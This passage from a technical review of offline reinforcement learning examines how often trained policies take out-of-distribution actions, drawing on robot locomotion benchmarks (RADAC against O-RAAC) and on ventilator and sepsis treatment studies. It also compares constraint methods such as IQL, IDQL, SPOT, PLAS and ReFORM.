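To measure OOD rates on robots, Fukazawa and colleagues used the D4RL tasks with random penalties that Armengol Urpí and colleagues had designed. Their settings were:

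| Robot | Risky condition | Penalty | Chance per step | Run ends early | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 10 (medium-expert) or 5 (medium-replay) | 70 | 5% | Never | 200 steps |
| Hopper | Torso more than 0.1 radians from upright | 50 | 10% | Beyond 0.2 radians | 500 steps |
| Walker2d | Torso more than 0.5 radians from upright | 30 | 10% | Beyond 1.0 radians | 500 steps |

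The penalties were added to the logged rewards before training, and the same rules applied in testing. No method received a signal marking the risky states, so each had to learn about them from the rewards.

Although a penalty is rare on any single step, a HalfCheetah that stayed above the speed limit for all 200 steps would incur about ten, for a total penalty of 700. In the worst tenth of runs, it would incur 15 or 16.

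On Hopper, leaning too far reduces the reward by an average of 5 per step, while the best policies that Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained earned only about 3 per step. A policy trained for average return should therefore also learn to stay upright, if its critic is accurate. This makes Hopper a weaker test of risk aversion than the ring, where the risky choice gives a higher average reward.

### Nearest-neighbour rates on the medium-expert data

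Fukazawa and colleagues then ran the trained policies and counted the actions that their nearest-neighbour detector flagged, with $\kappa = 3$. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds:

| Robot | RADAC | O-RAAC | O-RAAC with a diffusion anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.2% ± 0.2 | 29.3% ± 12.8 | 35.4% ± 25.9 |
| Walker2d | 1.0% ± 0.5 | 5.6% ± 3.3 | 18.5% ± 2.7 |
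| Hopper | 1.2% ± 0.2 | 11.6% ± 4.0 | 22.7% ± 6.6 |

RADAC chooses unsupported actions least often on every robot, by a factor of at least five. The authors predicted this from how the methods are built, and it is the most direct evidence available that adjusting an imitated action produces unsupported actions more often than applying the imitation loss to the acting policy.

The sizes of the differences are much less certain. The diffusion version's HalfCheetah rates have a standard deviation of 25.9 across three seeds, so the highest and lowest must be at least 45 percentage points apart. If variation between seeds is roughly normal, a 95% interval for O-RAAC's average rate on Walker2d is 5.6% ± 8.2, which includes RADAC's 1.0%. The diffusion version's rate on Walker2d is much more certain, at 18.5% ± 6.7.

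RADAC also differs from the O-RAAC methods in several ways besides the anchor. RADAC's training can clip the critic's targets to between −150 and 150, or −300 and 300, which limits how much the critic can overestimate an action's value. Fukazawa and colleagues also tuned the adjustment limit for the diffusion version but ran O-RAAC with its recommended settings. A larger limit would probably raise the OOD rate, so the diffusion version's higher rates don't show that a diffusion model is a worse anchor than a VAE.

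The table of rates omits Diffusion-QL and Flow Q-Learning, which would be the most useful comparisons to add. Diffusion-QL also applies its imitation loss to the acting policy, so a low rate of unsupported actions would suggest that this choice matters rather than the CVaR objective. A high rate would be hard to reconcile with the theory, because the bound on leakage holds whatever the critic is trained to predict.

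We also can't tell from a rate where the flagged actions are. HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six motors, yet O-RAAC's rate is five times higher on HalfCheetah. Its flagged actions there could be in gaps between modes or just past the edge of a single narrow mode. It would help to publish the distances $d_t$ alongside the rate and to check whether the closest recorded actions lie on one side of each flagged action or on both.

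### Do other detectors agree?

LOF and Mahalanobis distance have one advantage over the nearest-neighbour rate. Their thresholds flag a known share of the recorded data, so we can compare each policy with the log itself:

| Robot | Detector | Recorded data | RADAC | O-RAAC | O-RAAC with a diffusion anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | LOF | 1% | 0.4% ± 0.2 | 13.3% ± 20.4 | 3.3% ± 0.9 |
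| HalfCheetah | Mahalanobis | 5% | 2.1% ± 0.6 | 19.1% ± 19.6 | 30.3% ± 23.4 |
| Walker2d | LOF | 1% | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 7.0% ± 3.0 | 16.2% ± 3.9 |
| Walker2d | Mahalanobis | 5% | 3.1% ± 0.8 | 7.8% ± 1.9 | 15.9% ± 3.2 |
| Hopper | LOF | 1% | 0.4% ± 0.5 | 36.7% ± 1.5 | 39.6% ± 12.4 |
| Hopper | Mahalanobis | 5% | 5.6% ± 0.3 | 18.4% ± 11.4 | 15.2% ± 6.1 |

RADAC's rate is below that of the recorded data in five of the six rows and only slightly above it in the other. This suggests that RADAC's nearest-neighbour rate of about 1% may be mostly false alarms. The O-RAAC methods have higher rates than the recorded data in every row.

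RADAC chooses unsupported actions least often by every detector's count, but almost all the other results depend on the detector. LOF flags far fewer actions from the diffusion version of O-RAAC than the nearest-neighbour detector does on HalfCheetah, but many more on Hopper. Which of the two O-RAAC methods does worse also depends on the detector. The diffusion version does better by LOF on HalfCheetah and by Mahalanobis distance on Hopper.

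Some of this disagreement may arise because LOF and Mahalanobis distance test states and actions together. A policy that often reaches unfamiliar states would have a high out-of-distribution rate under these detectors even if all its actions were well supported.

Earlier versions of the same paper used a nearest-neighbour detector that compared each action with the whole log, regardless of the state. O-RAAC's rates were then 65% on HalfCheetah, 3.7% on Hopper and 2.8% on Walker2d. With the newer detector, which takes the state into account, the HalfCheetah rate is less than half as high and the other two are higher. RADAC's rates stayed at 2% or below throughout. The policies may also have changed between versions, so the detector might not account for the whole difference.

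In one of those versions, Mahalanobis distance flagged none of O-RAAC's Hopper actions and 0.4% of RADAC's. Fukazawa and colleagues explained that O-RAAC had collapsed most of its probability onto a single expert-like mode with very little spread, so a single Gaussian fitted to the data would not flag its actions. If that is right, the Hopper actions that the other detectors flagged were probably close to one mode but past the edge of the data, rather than in a gap between two modes like the one O-RAAC fills on the ring-and-centre data.

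### Training with only one part of the loss

To see which term of RADAC's loss keeps the policy on the data, Fukazawa and colleagues trained it with each term alone on two medium-replay datasets, again with three seeds:

| Dataset | Loss | Average return | CVaR | OOD action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-replay | Both terms | 585.9 | 128.3 | 0.49% |
| | Imitation only | 617.3 | −95.6 | 0.46% |
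| | CVaR only | −14.4 | −53.0 | 62.87% |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | Both terms | 518.7 | 341.0 | 2.08% |
| | Imitation only | 485.9 | 269.5 | 2.42% |
| | CVaR only | 2.9 | −28.3 | 12.97% |

The imitation term clearly keeps the OOD rate down. Without it, the rate on Walker2d is more than 100 times higher and the policy earns no reward. A risk-averse objective does not prevent OOD actions on its own, presumably because the critic's estimate of the worst outcomes is as unreliable off the data as its estimate of the average.

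Adding the CVaR term to imitation barely changes the rate of flagged actions. This comparison is more informative than the one with O-RAAC because the two policies differ only in that term. The imitation-only policy also provides a rough substitute for the missing held-out rate. No critic influences its actions, and the detector still flags 2.42% of them on HalfCheetah, so RADAC's 2.08% there doesn't indicate a problem.

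On Walker2d, the CVaR term raises the average return of the worst tenth of runs by more than 200 but lowers the average over all runs by about 30. On HalfCheetah, it improves both. The policy can evidently become safer by choosing differently among supported actions.

A high acceptance rate does not mean that a policy performs well. The detector accepts 87% of the actions chosen by the HalfCheetah policy trained on CVaR alone, yet that policy gets almost no reward in 200 steps. One possible reason is that medium-replay data include the early, nearly random stages of training, so they contain a wide variety of torques for a robot that is hardly moving. The detector would then accept many torques that do not help the robot run.

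The ablation doesn't include a version with an anchor. A fair test of the perturbation design would use RADAC's diffusion model and critic, freeze the diffusion model after imitation, and train only a bounded adjustment to its actions. O-RAAC with a diffusion anchor is close to this, but it was tuned separately, which could also affect the comparison.

### Do lower rates come with higher returns?

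In the main comparison, RADAC has the highest average return and the highest CVaR on all six datasets, against six other methods and over five seeds. Fukazawa and colleagues also published a second comparison at a fixed checkpoint, to rule out the possibility that choosing checkpoints afterwards had influenced the result. The rankings there are quite different. The table gives CVaR for RADAC, O-RAAC and Flow Q-Learning (FQL):

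| Dataset | RADAC, main | O-RAAC, main | FQL, main | RADAC, fixed | O-RAAC, fixed | FQL, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 805 | 743 | 754 | 4,668 | 3,693 | 4,025 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 573 | 359 | 468 | 323 | 205 | 448 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 801 | 375 | −9 | −1,095 | 401 | 78 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 279 | −34 | 225 | 1,401 | 162 | 568 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 145 | −204 | 5 | −310 | −359 | −30 |
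| Hopper medium-replay | −8 | −129 | −62 | −87 | −180 | −33 |

At the fixed checkpoint, RADAC has the best CVaR on only one dataset, HalfCheetah medium-expert. RAFMAC has the best CVaR on two, HalfCheetah medium-replay and Walker2d medium-replay, and Flow Q-Learning has the best on two others.

The two comparisons probably differ in run length as well as checkpoint. Fukazawa and colleagues describe the second as an evaluation after 1,000 gradient steps, but RADAC's average return on HalfCheetah medium-expert is 5,659. Over a 200-step run, that would be about 28 per step, while D4RL's reference expert earns about 12. The returns make more sense if the runs lasted 1,000 steps, D4RL's usual length. Longer runs give a robot more time to drift into unfamiliar states, so they could change the rankings even if the policies were the same.

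O-RAAC does best on Hopper medium-expert. At the fixed checkpoint it leads on both measures, with an average return of 660, while RADAC comes last with −765. Fukazawa and colleagues suggest that the anchor makes early training more stable when penalties are sparse and a fall ends the run. They describe O-RAAC as having strong returns and few safety violations on this dataset.

RADAC's reported result on this dataset changed between versions of the paper, from an average return of 131 and a CVaR of −167 to an average return of 1,278 and a CVaR of 801. The figures for the other methods that appear in both versions did not change. The uncertainty is also large on Walker2d medium-expert, where RADAC's CVaR of 573 has a standard error of 895. We can infer little about a policy that earns −765 from an OOD rate measured on one that earns 1,278, even if the same algorithm produced both.

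A policy can also have a high OOD rate and still earn good returns. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, O-RAAC has a nearest-neighbour OOD rate of 29%, but it averages a return of 796 in the main comparison, not far behind RADAC's 917. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that O-RAAC had the best CVaR among the methods they compared on data from a single expert: 595 on HalfCheetah, 1,172 on Walker2d and 980 on Hopper. BEAR, which has no anchor, reached 44, 1,017 and 852.

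The results for the diffusion version are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues, who introduced it as UDAC, reported scores of 94 to 114 on D4RL's ordinary medium-expert datasets, where O-RAAC scored 18 to 28. When Fukazawa and colleagues ran it on the versions with penalties, it earned less than O-RAAC on all three robots. The penalties change the rewards, but the reversal is so complete that Fukazawa and colleagues' version may also have been less well tuned than the original. Its OOD rates of 18.5–35.4% may therefore be higher than those of a well-tuned UDAC.

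### Measurements by other groups

There is little independent evidence on how often trained policies choose OOD actions. Wang and colleagues tracked the share of OOD actions while training their own method, and it fell steadily on every dataset. The share was lowest on medium-replay data, higher on medium data and highest on medium-expert data. They attribute the medium-expert result to that data's narrow support around near-optimal behaviour. This can explain only the expert half of the dataset, because the other half comes from a partly trained controller, as medium data do. The share might also rise if the policy chooses actions that lie between those of the two controllers, and their figures do not separate these explanations.

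RADAC's rates only partly follow the same order. On Walker2d, its rate is lower on medium-replay (0.5%) than on medium-expert (1.0%), but on HalfCheetah it is higher (2.1% against 1.2%). The nearest-neighbour threshold depends on how tightly packed each dataset is, so comparing rates between datasets is less reliable than comparing policies on the same dataset.

*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses t-SNE plots to compare the actions of BCQ, TD3+BC and its own method on HalfCheetah. On the random data, most of TD3+BC's actions appeared out-of-distribution and clustered to one side of the recorded ones, which is consistent with a steady slope in the critic pushing actions in one direction despite the squared-error penalty. On the medium-replay data, the actions of all three methods matched the dataset well, including those of BCQ, which also uses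 anchors.

This is mild evidence that anchor methods don't always choose many unsupported actions, but unsupported actions could easily go unnoticed in such plots if they made up only a few per cent of the total. Neither group tested O-RAAC or RADAC, so the measured difference between those two still comes only from RADAC's own designers.

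## When does an unsupported action do harm?

An OOD rate counts unsupported actions but does not measure the harm they do. They can do harm both during training and in use. During training, their estimated values can enter the critic's targets and corrupt the values of recorded actions, even though no robot performs the unsupported ones. In use, the robot performs them, and the log contains no evidence about the result.

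If unsupported actions distort the targets, the critic may rank the recorded torques wrongly, and the policy can then do badly without ever leaving the data. The policy network can also output a torque that nobody recorded, even if the critic was trained only on recorded actions and is accurate on all of them.

In training, an error matters mainly if it changes which action looks best. Suppose the walking robot's recorded torques are worth 50, and the critic gives an unrecorded torque a value of 45 when its true value is 5. The maximum in the target still comes from a recorded torque, so this error of 40 does not spread. It would do harm only if the policy applied that torque anyway, for example because it is random.

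### How small rates add up

If a policy takes unsupported actions independently with probability $\delta$ per step, the chance of at least one in $T$ steps is $1-(1-\delta)^T$:

| Rate per step | 18 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |

One treatment decision every four hours for three days makes 18 steps, while the longest Hopper and Walker2d runs in the tests by Fukazawa and colleagues last 500. About 1% of RADAC's actions there were flagged. At that rate, a full-length run would contain five flagged actions on average, and nearly every such run would contain at least one.

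Consecutive frames are similar, so flags probably come in bursts rather than independently. If they came in bursts of 25 steps, only about 18% of runs would contain a flag, but in those runs the robot would spend 25 consecutive steps off the data.

Most of the flagged actions were evidently either false alarms or survivable, since RADAC's average return of 1,278 on Hopper would take over 400 steps at the roughly 3 per step that good policies earn. If 1% of actions were unsupported and one in ten of those ended the run, 39% of 500-step runs would end early. If only one in a hundred did, 5% would.

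A single unsupported action can do lasting harm by taking the robot somewhere new. A torque of 0.9 might throw the torso further forward than in any recorded state. The policy's next torque is then also a guess, and a bad one tips the robot further. The robot's ability to recover can therefore matter as much as its rate of unsupported actions. If it never gets back to familiar states, it spends an average of about $\delta T^2/2$ steps in unfamiliar ones, which is 12.5 steps for a rate $\delta$ of 0.01% and a run of $T = 500$ steps. If it recovers within ten steps each time, the average is at most 0.5.

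Supported actions can also lead to unfamiliar states. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point this out for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They aim to keep both states and actions within the data for a whole course of treatment, with probability above $1-\beta_0$. For $\beta_0 = 5\%$ and 500 steps, the chance of leaving the data would have to be about 0.01% per step. They find that condition too hard to impose directly, so they limit the expected discounted number of departures instead.

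### How much can the worst outcomes change?

Fukazawa and colleagues prove a limit on how much a change of policy can affect CVaR in a single state. Let each action have a score between $m$ and $M$, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two policies' action distributions. The proof has three steps:

1. Pair the two policies' random draws so that they choose the same action as often as possible. They then differ with probability $\mathrm{TV}$.
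2. The scores are equal when the actions are, and otherwise differ by at most $M-m$. The average difference is therefore at most $(M-m)\,\mathrm{TV}$.
3. CVaR averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$, so it gives any outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. This can magnify the average difference by at most $1/\alpha$.

Together these give

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\beta)\big| \le \frac{M-m}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\beta)$$

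For a range of 50, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.02, CVaR can fall by at most 10, and a policy can reach this limit. If every recorded action scores 50 and the new policy in 2% of cases takes actions that score 0, the mean falls by only 1, but CVaR falls by 10, from 50 to 40.

The bound is informative only when the distance is below $\alpha$, because at $\alpha$ the limit equals the whole range. Fukazawa and colleagues also give a version that replaces the distance with $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that version is informative only when the forward KL is below 0.02, which is very strict.

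It also does not extend to whole runs. Two policies that differ by 0.02 at every step could differ somewhere in 11% of runs after six steps, which is more than $\alpha$. The range of scores can also be a problem. On HalfCheetah, the penalties alone could in principle total 14,000 over 200 steps, and a distance of 0.02 would then allow CVaR to change by 2,800.

Being close to the behaviour policy is reassuring only if that policy is safe. In the ring-and-centre problem, where the ring has a much worse CVaR than the centre, a policy within 0.02 of the data would have to choose the ring at least 78% of the time.

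Hospital records also contain hazardous decisions. The AI Clinician, trained on intensive-care records, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. Human clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079.

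When mean arterial pressure was below 55, clinicians gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid 54% of the time. That action is supported by the data, whether or not it is safe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may have had good reasons that the records omit.

### The case for nearby actions

An unrecorded action may be harmless, or even better than the recorded ones, if returns change gradually with the action. Suppose the true value changes by at most $L$ per unit of torque. Moving 0.05 from a recorded torque then loses at most $0.05L$, or 0.5 if $L = 10$, and could gain as much. In the PLAS experiments by Zhou and colleagues, small adjustments raised scores on all three medium datasets. But if every step lost 0.5, the total loss could reach 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a policy that stays close to recorded actions can still lose a lot.

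Mao and colleagues' two bounds in support of staying near the data offer only limited reassurance. The first limits how sharply the critic's estimate can change between nearby actions, but not how sharply the true return can change. If a slightly larger torque makes the robot fall, a smooth critic will be wrong about the return for that torque.

The second bound applies when next-state probabilities change by at most $K$ per unit of action, and it limits the change in the states a policy visits. To keep that change below 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, $K\epsilon$ must be below about 0.002.

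In a deterministic simulator, no finite $K$ exists, because two slightly different torques lead with certainty to different next states, so the two distributions do not overlap. Random disturbances make $K$ finite but possibly large. For example, if the next state shifts by one unit per unit of torque and has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, $K$ is about 80, and $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.000025. This bound does not establish that small changes have small effects, though that may still be true on many tasks.

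### Mildly Conservative Q-Learning and action noise

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the critic may overrate unsupported actions as long as it ranks them below the best supported one. In the ideal version of their method, each unsupported action gets the value

$$\max_{a' \in \mathrm{supp}(\beta)} Q(s,a') - c$$

for some small positive $c$. An unsupported action then never supplies the maximum in a target, however bad it really is. For finite states and actions, they prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

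The practical version draws $N$ actions from an imitator and uses the highest of their values, without subtracting $c$. If the imitator is within total variation $d < 1/2$ of $\beta$, the expected target exceeds the best supported value by at most

$$\big(1-(1-2d)^N\big)\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $d = 0.01$, $N = 10$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 18, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. With $d = 0.001$, it is about 2. The imitator must therefore be very accurate to justify Lyu and colleagues' summary that "no erroneous overestimation" will occur.

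The method reportedly scores higher than strong earlier methods on most D4RL locomotion tasks, especially with non-expert data, which suggests that harsher penalties are often unnecessary. But it mainly protects the training targets. It ranks an unsupported action just below the best supported one, so a policy with some randomness may still take that action, whatever its real consequences.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, give the critic explicit training on unrecorded actions. They add noise to a recorded action $a$ to get $a'$, and train $Q(s,a')$ towards

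$$y - \|a-a'\|^2$$

where $y$ is the usual target for $a$. Take the walking robot, whose recorded torques lie between −0.3 and 0.3 and are worth about 50. An unrecorded torque of 0.9 is between 0.6 and 1.2 from these, so its value would settle between 48.6 and 49.6, instead of drifting up to 80. Most of the correction comes from having a target there at all, since the penalty itself is small.

Oh and Lee prove that this training gives the correct values for a modified problem in which an unrecorded action has the same consequences as a randomly chosen recorded one, usually a nearby one, minus the penalty. Too much noise weakens the preference for nearby actions. In their two-mode illustration, the modes stay distinct at a noise variance of 0.5 but blur together from 0.75 upwards, and values far from the data become too high. They recommend noise with a sharper peak and heavier tails than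 a Gaussian.

### Contact, thresholds and obstacles

The assumption that nearby actions have similar results fails where a small change in action has a large effect. A gripper that closes slightly less may drop a cup, and a foot that swings slightly lower may catch on a step. In the Hopper tests with penalties, a run ends once the robot leans more than 0.2 radians, so a slightly different action can end it.

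An obstacle between two valid routes is worse, because an action between two safe ones can cause a collision. Suppose steering by −1 or 1 avoids the obstacle and both are worth 50. Action noise would lead the critic to estimate a value of about 49 for steering straight ahead, even though this hits the obstacle. A policy that only maximises the critic's estimate would still steer around it. But a squared-error imitation loss favours steering straight ahead, and a difference of 1 in value may be too small to overcome that. The regression policy that Datres and colleagues tested on a surgical robot failed in this way.

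### Ventilators and sepsis

Some policies trained for medical use have recommended poorly supported actions. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) compares two policies trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Every four hours for up to 72 hours, each policy chose one of seven ranges for each of three ventilator settings. One policy used DDQN (double deep Q-network), which has no protection against unsupported actions. The other, DeepVent, used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the critic's values for actions missing from the data.

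DDQN often recommended more than 15 ml of air per breath for each kilogram of ideal body weight, when the usual range is 4–8 ml. It also recommended end-of-breath pressures of up to 15 cmH₂O, a level physicians rarely used. Its average value estimate exceeded 1, the highest return possible in the evaluation data, so Kondrup and colleagues suggest that overestimation caused these recommendations. DeepVent mostly stayed within the usual ranges. The comparison pools all patients, so it does not show how unusual each recommendation was for that patient.

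Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested what such recommendations might do to patients. They trained policies on records from 11,585 patients and ran them on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients calibrated with data from a German hospital. The safety limits covered blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure. T-CQL is their own version of CQL, with a stronger penalty where the model is uncertain:

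| Policy | All safety limits met | Value estimated from the records |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 22.5% | Excluded for overestimation |
| CQL | 34.7% | 0.79 |
| BCQ | 41.8% | 0.63 |
| Clinicians | 43.9% | 0.46 |
| T-CQL | 48.0% | 0.87 |

The unconstrained policy chose more extreme settings and did worst, which is the best evidence here that unsupported recommendations could harm patients. But CQL and BCQ also did worse than the clinicians, even though their estimated values were much higher. T-CQL's advantage over the clinicians amounts to about four of the 98 simulated patients.

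Many more actions can be unsupported when each one combines several settings. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) divided six ventilator settings into ranges and found only 1,870 of the 26,880 possible combinations in their data. They removed the rest from the policy's options because a policy trained with a conservative penalty might still choose them. Some of the missing combinations, such as very little air with very little oxygen, are clearly dangerous, but others may just be uncommon.

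A policy can choose a recorded combination and still lead to an unrecorded dose, because it chooses a range that a clinician or a fixed rule must then convert to a number. Yousuf and colleagues found that this conversion shifts the distribution of actions and may move the policy into regions where its predictions are very uncertain.

The AI Clinician's developers excluded rare decisions from the start. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the model's 750 patient states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

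Avoiding actions with little support in the data can also do harm. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) reports an experiment in which BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 ml of intravenous fluid in a four-hour period, although clinicians gave such doses more often. The effects of these doses were hard to estimate because the records contained fewer examples of them, from more varied patients. Clinicians typically give them to critically ill patients, for whom guidelines recommend more than two litres in some cases.

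## What keeps actions inside the data, and what does it cost?

A method can restrict the actions that enter the critic's training targets, the actions that the finished policy takes, or both. Some methods keep out-of-distribution actions out of the targets entirely but still let the finished policy take actions that fall in gaps in the data. Others keep the policy within the support of a model trained to imitate the data, which helps only to the extent that the model is accurate. Strict constraints can make a policy miss good actions that are rare in the data.

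### Learning values only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced IQL, which trains its critic without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. A normal target needs the highest value available in the next state. IQL estimates that value with a second network, $V(s)$, which it trains only on recorded pairs by minimising

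$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary squared error, and $V$ settles at the average value of the recorded actions. At higher $\tau$, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so $V$ moves up towards the value of the best recorded action. The result is an expectile. The critic's target is then $r + \gamma V(s')$.

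Applying the asymmetric loss directly to the critic would give actions credit for lucky outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0 or 100 on the toss of a coin. At $\tau = 0.9$, the critic's estimate would be 90 instead of the average, 50. Training $V$ separately avoids this because the critic has already averaged over the outcomes.

As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value in the support. But Kostrikov and colleagues suggest 0.7 for D4RL's locomotion tasks and 0.9 for AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. At those settings a rare good action hardly counts. If 97% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 50 and 3% are worth 60, then

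$$V = 50 + 10\cdot\frac{0.03\,\tau}{0.03\,\tau + 0.97\,(1-\tau)}$$

which is 50.7 at $\tau = 0.7$, 52.2 at 0.9 and 57.5 at 0.99. Raising $\tau$ has a price too: *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that a high setting cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

IQL protects only the critic from out-of-distribution actions. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp\{c\,(Q-V)\}$, where $c$ is a constant. If the policy is a single Gaussian, it can still put much of its probability in a gap in the data. In the two-mode example, weights of nine to one left 43% of the probability in the gap.

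### Choosing the best of several imitated actions

Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, accept IQL's critic but object to its Gaussian policy, because the policy that the critic implies can have several modes. They train a diffusion model to imitate the data, draw several actions from it, and pick one with a probability that depends on the critic:

$$a_1,\dots,a_N \sim G(s), \qquad P(\text{choose } a_i) = \frac{w(s,a_i)}{\sum_j w(s,a_j)}$$

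If all the weight goes to the highest-valued sample, this method is BCQ with an adjustment limit of zero. Nothing adjusts an action after the imitator produces it, so the policy can only take actions that the imitator could produce.

However, more samples make every rare action easier to find, good or bad. If the policy always takes the highest-valued sample and an event has probability $p$ per sample, it turns up at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

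| Samples | Finds a good mode holding 1% of the data | Takes an unsupported action, if the imitator leaks 0.1% and the critic overrates every leaked action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Goo and Niekum (2022) add a filter in ARQ, the method from *Know Your Boundaries*. For each state in the log, ARQ draws 30 actions from a score-based model (a close relative of a diffusion model) and drops any with an estimated density below $e^{-5}$ (about 0.007). The critic's target uses one of the highest-valued actions that remain. But the same model produces the samples and estimates their density, so the filter can't remove an action if the model wrongly gives it a high density.

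Sampling is also slow. Goo and Niekum's workstation, with an older graphics card, produced 90,000 samples an hour, so even one sample for each of a million states would take 11 hours. They generate the samples only once, before training the critic.

Their experiments also compare two ways of using the same critic. One uses it to choose among actions sampled from an imitator, and the other trains a separate policy network by weighted imitation. On a task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, the first scored 71 and the second scored 3. The critic seems to have contributed almost nothing to the score of 71, since the imitator alone scored 70. On the AntMaze tasks, the separate network did better, with a total of 416 to 327.

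### A penalty on low density

SPOT, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains an ordinary policy $\mu$ and penalises it for choosing actions with a low estimated density:

$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\mu(s)) + \lambda \log\hat\beta(\mu(s)\mid s)\big]$$

If the data form one Gaussian mode with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the critic's value rises with slope $g$, the best action under SPOT is $g\sigma^2/\lambda$ away from the centre, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. SPOT therefore lets the policy move much less when the data are tight, as we would want from a support constraint. TD3+BC's squared-error penalty lets it move equally far whether the data are tight or spread out.

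It also keeps the policy out of gaps between modes, provided that the density estimate is good. In the example with modes at −1 and 1, the true log-density is about 49 lower in the middle of the gap than at either mode, so the critic would have to overrate a gap action by more than $49\lambda$ to draw the policy there. If the autoencoder instead blurs the modes and gives the gap a hundredth of the peak density, an overestimate of only $4.6\lambda$ is enough.

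Wu and colleagues tried a tighter estimate of the autoencoder's density and found no improvement. This doesn't settle whether a better density model would help, because a tighter estimate doesn't remove the blur in the model's density.

SPOT also gives up some freedom. Its theory treats all actions above a threshold alike, but its penalty always favours the more common of two supported actions. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* restores the threshold by setting the penalty to zero above it and to a fixed $\lambda$ below it. A small error in the density near the threshold can then switch the whole penalty on or off, while SPOT's penalty would barely change. The paper therefore replaces the autoencoder, whose density errors it calls considerable, with a diffusion model.

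### Choosing the imitator's noise

In PLAS, by Zhou and colleagues, the policy chooses the code $z$ that a VAE's decoder $f$ turns into an action:

$$a = f(z,s), \qquad z = \pi(s), \qquad -2 \le z_i \le 2$$

Most of the codes the decoder learned from lie in this range, so its outputs there should resemble the data. On the medium-expert data, PLAS outscored BCQ by 96.6 to 64.7 on HalfCheetah, 111.0 to 62.7 on Hopper and 89.6 to 57.5 on Walker2d.

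Zhou and colleagues also trained a real robot to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth, using about 7,000 recorded steps of mixed quality and 300 from an expert. PLAS performed about as well as the expert, while behaviour cloning failed.

The best limit on the codes varies by dataset. Of the four values tested, a limit of 2 worked well on most of the locomotion datasets, but 0.5 was best on two of them.

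*ReFORM* (February 2026) replaces the VAE with a flow and makes the limit exact. During imitation, it draws the noise evenly from a ball of radius $l$, so no noise ever falls outside. A second flow then learns to produce noise that leads to valuable actions. It moves a point $z_k$ in small steps, and if a step would take the point out of the ball, to $\hat z$, it removes the outward part of the movement:

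$$z_{k+1} = \hat z - \langle \hat z - z_k,\, n\rangle\, n = \langle z_k, n\rangle\, n, \qquad n = \frac{\hat z}{\|\hat z\|}$$

The corrected point has a norm no larger than that of $z_k$, which was already in the ball, so the noise always stays in the ball. Every action is therefore in the imitating flow's support, and there is no penalty weight to tune. In an ablation, a version with unbounded Gaussian noise learned nothing.

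### What the imitator puts in the gap

The guarantee applies to the imitator's support. The imitator is a continuous map from noise to actions, so if it reproduces two modes of the data, its support also includes a path of actions across the gap between them.

This may hardly matter for an imitator that samples its noise at random, because few draws produce actions in the gap, but a policy that chooses its noise can produce such actions every time. In the earlier VAE example, the most typical code, 0, decodes to an action of 0, in the middle of the gap. Limiting the codes to between −2 and 2 does not exclude it. With a steeper map, a narrower range of noise leads to the gap, but training can still steer the policy into that range if the critic overrates the actions in the gap.

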